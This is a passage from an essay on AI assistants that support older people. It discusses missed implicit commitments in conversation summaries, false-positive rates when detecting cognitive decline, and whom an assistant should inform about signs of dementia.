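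One example is Ann, a woman in her seventies whose doctor suspects diabetes. At several earlier visits the doctor urged her to see a dietitian. This time the doctor mentions an eye specialist by name, then says only that they have talked a lot about sweets and could find alternatives. Ann replies, "If you think it will help, what do I have to lose?" She has just agreed to see the dietitian, though neither of them mentioned one at this visit. An assistant that summarised the conversation literally would record the eye appointment and miss the other commitment. Ann might then break her word and harm her health without realising either.

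Calendar entries can conflict even when their times don't overlap. Ann arranges breakfast with her daughter before a medical appointment, but she has to fast for 12 hours beforehand, so she can't do both. Someone also has to notice if her test results never arrive, which requires knowing who was supposed to send them and how long they should take.

Language models have improved greatly since London and colleagues wrote this in 2023, and a current one would probably understand Ann's rhetorical question and notice the clash with fasting. But better language skills don't help when the information is missing, for example if the assistant wasn't present at the earlier visits or couldn't see Ann nod in agreement. On MemoProBench, models had great difficulty finding the relevant memory even when a year of memories was available.

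The usual safeguard is to ask the user to check the record. London and colleagues point out that too much checking gives the work back to the person who needed help, and that the users who need the most help may be least able to spot an error. A better check would often involve the other person in the conversation. With Ann's permission, the assistant could read its summary aloud before she leaves the surgery, and the doctor would notice that it left out the dietitian.

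### Detecting decline

An assistant that Ruth uses every day may notice her memory getting worse before she does, and well before her daughter or doctor. It has records of the questions she repeated, the bills she didn't pay and the tablets she took only after a reminder. London and colleagues expect assistants to identify gradual decline in this way, and warn that a projection of a person's future decline is new and very sensitive information that the person never supplied.

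Serban (2026) describes a British project in which an automated service telephones people with dementia who live in homes fitted with sensors. The calls cover routine matters and alerts, and software analyses the person's speech for signs of cognitive change. Deployment began in late August 2026, and the team plans to collect data for at least six months. The protocol, published on 1 December, contains no results on accuracy. Because the participants already have dementia, success would show that speech can help track a known illness, which is easier than detecting one in someone who thinks they are well.

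Even a fairly accurate detector would give many people wrong results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users have the condition (a *prevalence* of 10%), and the detector flags 80% of them (its *sensitivity*) and clears 85% of the rest (its *specificity*).

| | Have the condition | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

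Only 80 (37%) of the 215 people flagged have dementia. If the company told all 215 that they probably had it, it would be wrong about 135 of them. Among younger users, where prevalence is perhaps 2%, only about 10% of those flagged would have it. Another 20 people with dementia would not be flagged, so not being flagged doesn't mean a user is well.

An assistant can make this worse by testing continually. If a monthly test had a 15% chance of a false alarm for a healthy user, and errors were independent, that user would have an 86% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.85¹²). Requiring a second positive test of the same quality would help. If errors were independent, 76% of the people flagged twice would have the condition, though the two tests together would miss 36 of the 100 who were ill. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who does badly on a speech test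 because she is deaf, or is speaking her second language, will probably do badly again.

The assistant's help also distorts the evidence. If Ruth starts taking fewer tablets before the reminder arrives, she may only have learned to wait for it. Grief, poor sleep, a new medicine or a confusing software update could produce the same pattern. A log of lapses can justify asking about Ruth's health, but the assistant can't tell from the log whether her health is the cause.

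### Whom to tell

The best argument for telling Ruth is that knowing early gives her choices she will lose later. She can make a lasting power of attorney, which appoints someone to decide for her, only while she has the capacity to do so. A doctor may find a treatable cause, such as depression, a thyroid problem or drug side effects. The information is also about her, so the company shouldn't keep it from her.

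But most of the people flagged in the example would be frightened needlessly. Some people would rather not know about an illness that no treatment can reverse, and a phone notification is a bad way to find out. A written estimate could also affect her insurance or driving licence. These objections are strong against announcing a diagnosis, but weaker against reporting what the assistant has seen. It could tell her, "You've needed a reminder on 24 evenings this month, up from nine in the spring. A check-up might be worthwhile." That is accurate whether or not she is ill. It will still worry her, so she should be able to decline such messages beforehand.

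Telling her daughter could bring Ruth practical help and protection from fraud, and the daughter may already be worried. But relatives can overreact, and some have an interest in the money or the house. Once the daughter hears the word "dementia", she may treat every mistake as a symptom, and Ruth can't undo that. The man in Löbe and Petersen's study expected to be reproached just for walking to the lake. The UN Committee notes that people who decide for others usually gain access to a wide range of personal information, and it wants those who support a person to fully respect that person's privacy.

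Unlike the assistant or the daughter, a doctor can test Ruth properly and look for other causes. Doctors also have a duty of confidentiality. But a direct report to the doctor would put the estimate in her medical notes before she had agreed to an assessment. If every company sent such reports, surgeries would also have to see 135 healthy people to find 80 ill ones. It is usually better to give Ruth the record and let her take it to the appointment.

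While she is well, Ruth should decide separately whether the assistant should look for signs of decline, whether it should tell her if it finds any, and whether it should tell anyone else, and if so, how long she should have to act first. Her daughter shouldn't decide for her, even if the daughter installed the assistant, and the company shouldn't treat one general consent form as an answer to these questions. If Ruth doesn't want anyone to look, the company shouldn't calculate the estimate at all, because a hidden score could still leak or influence what the assistant does. The assistant can keep reminding her about the tablet without the estimate.

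If Ruth never chose, the most defensible default is to tell her first, describe what happened rather than what it might mean, and tell nobody else without her agreement. If she can't follow the message even with help, the assistant should take the question to whoever has legal authority to act for her and share only as much of the log as they need. The hardest case is someone who asked for complete secrecy, since she might now be taking two blood thinners a night and be unable to reconsider that request. The assistant should then get help for the overdose but keep the estimate of her decline private. Ruth should hear about that exception at 71, while she can still object to it.
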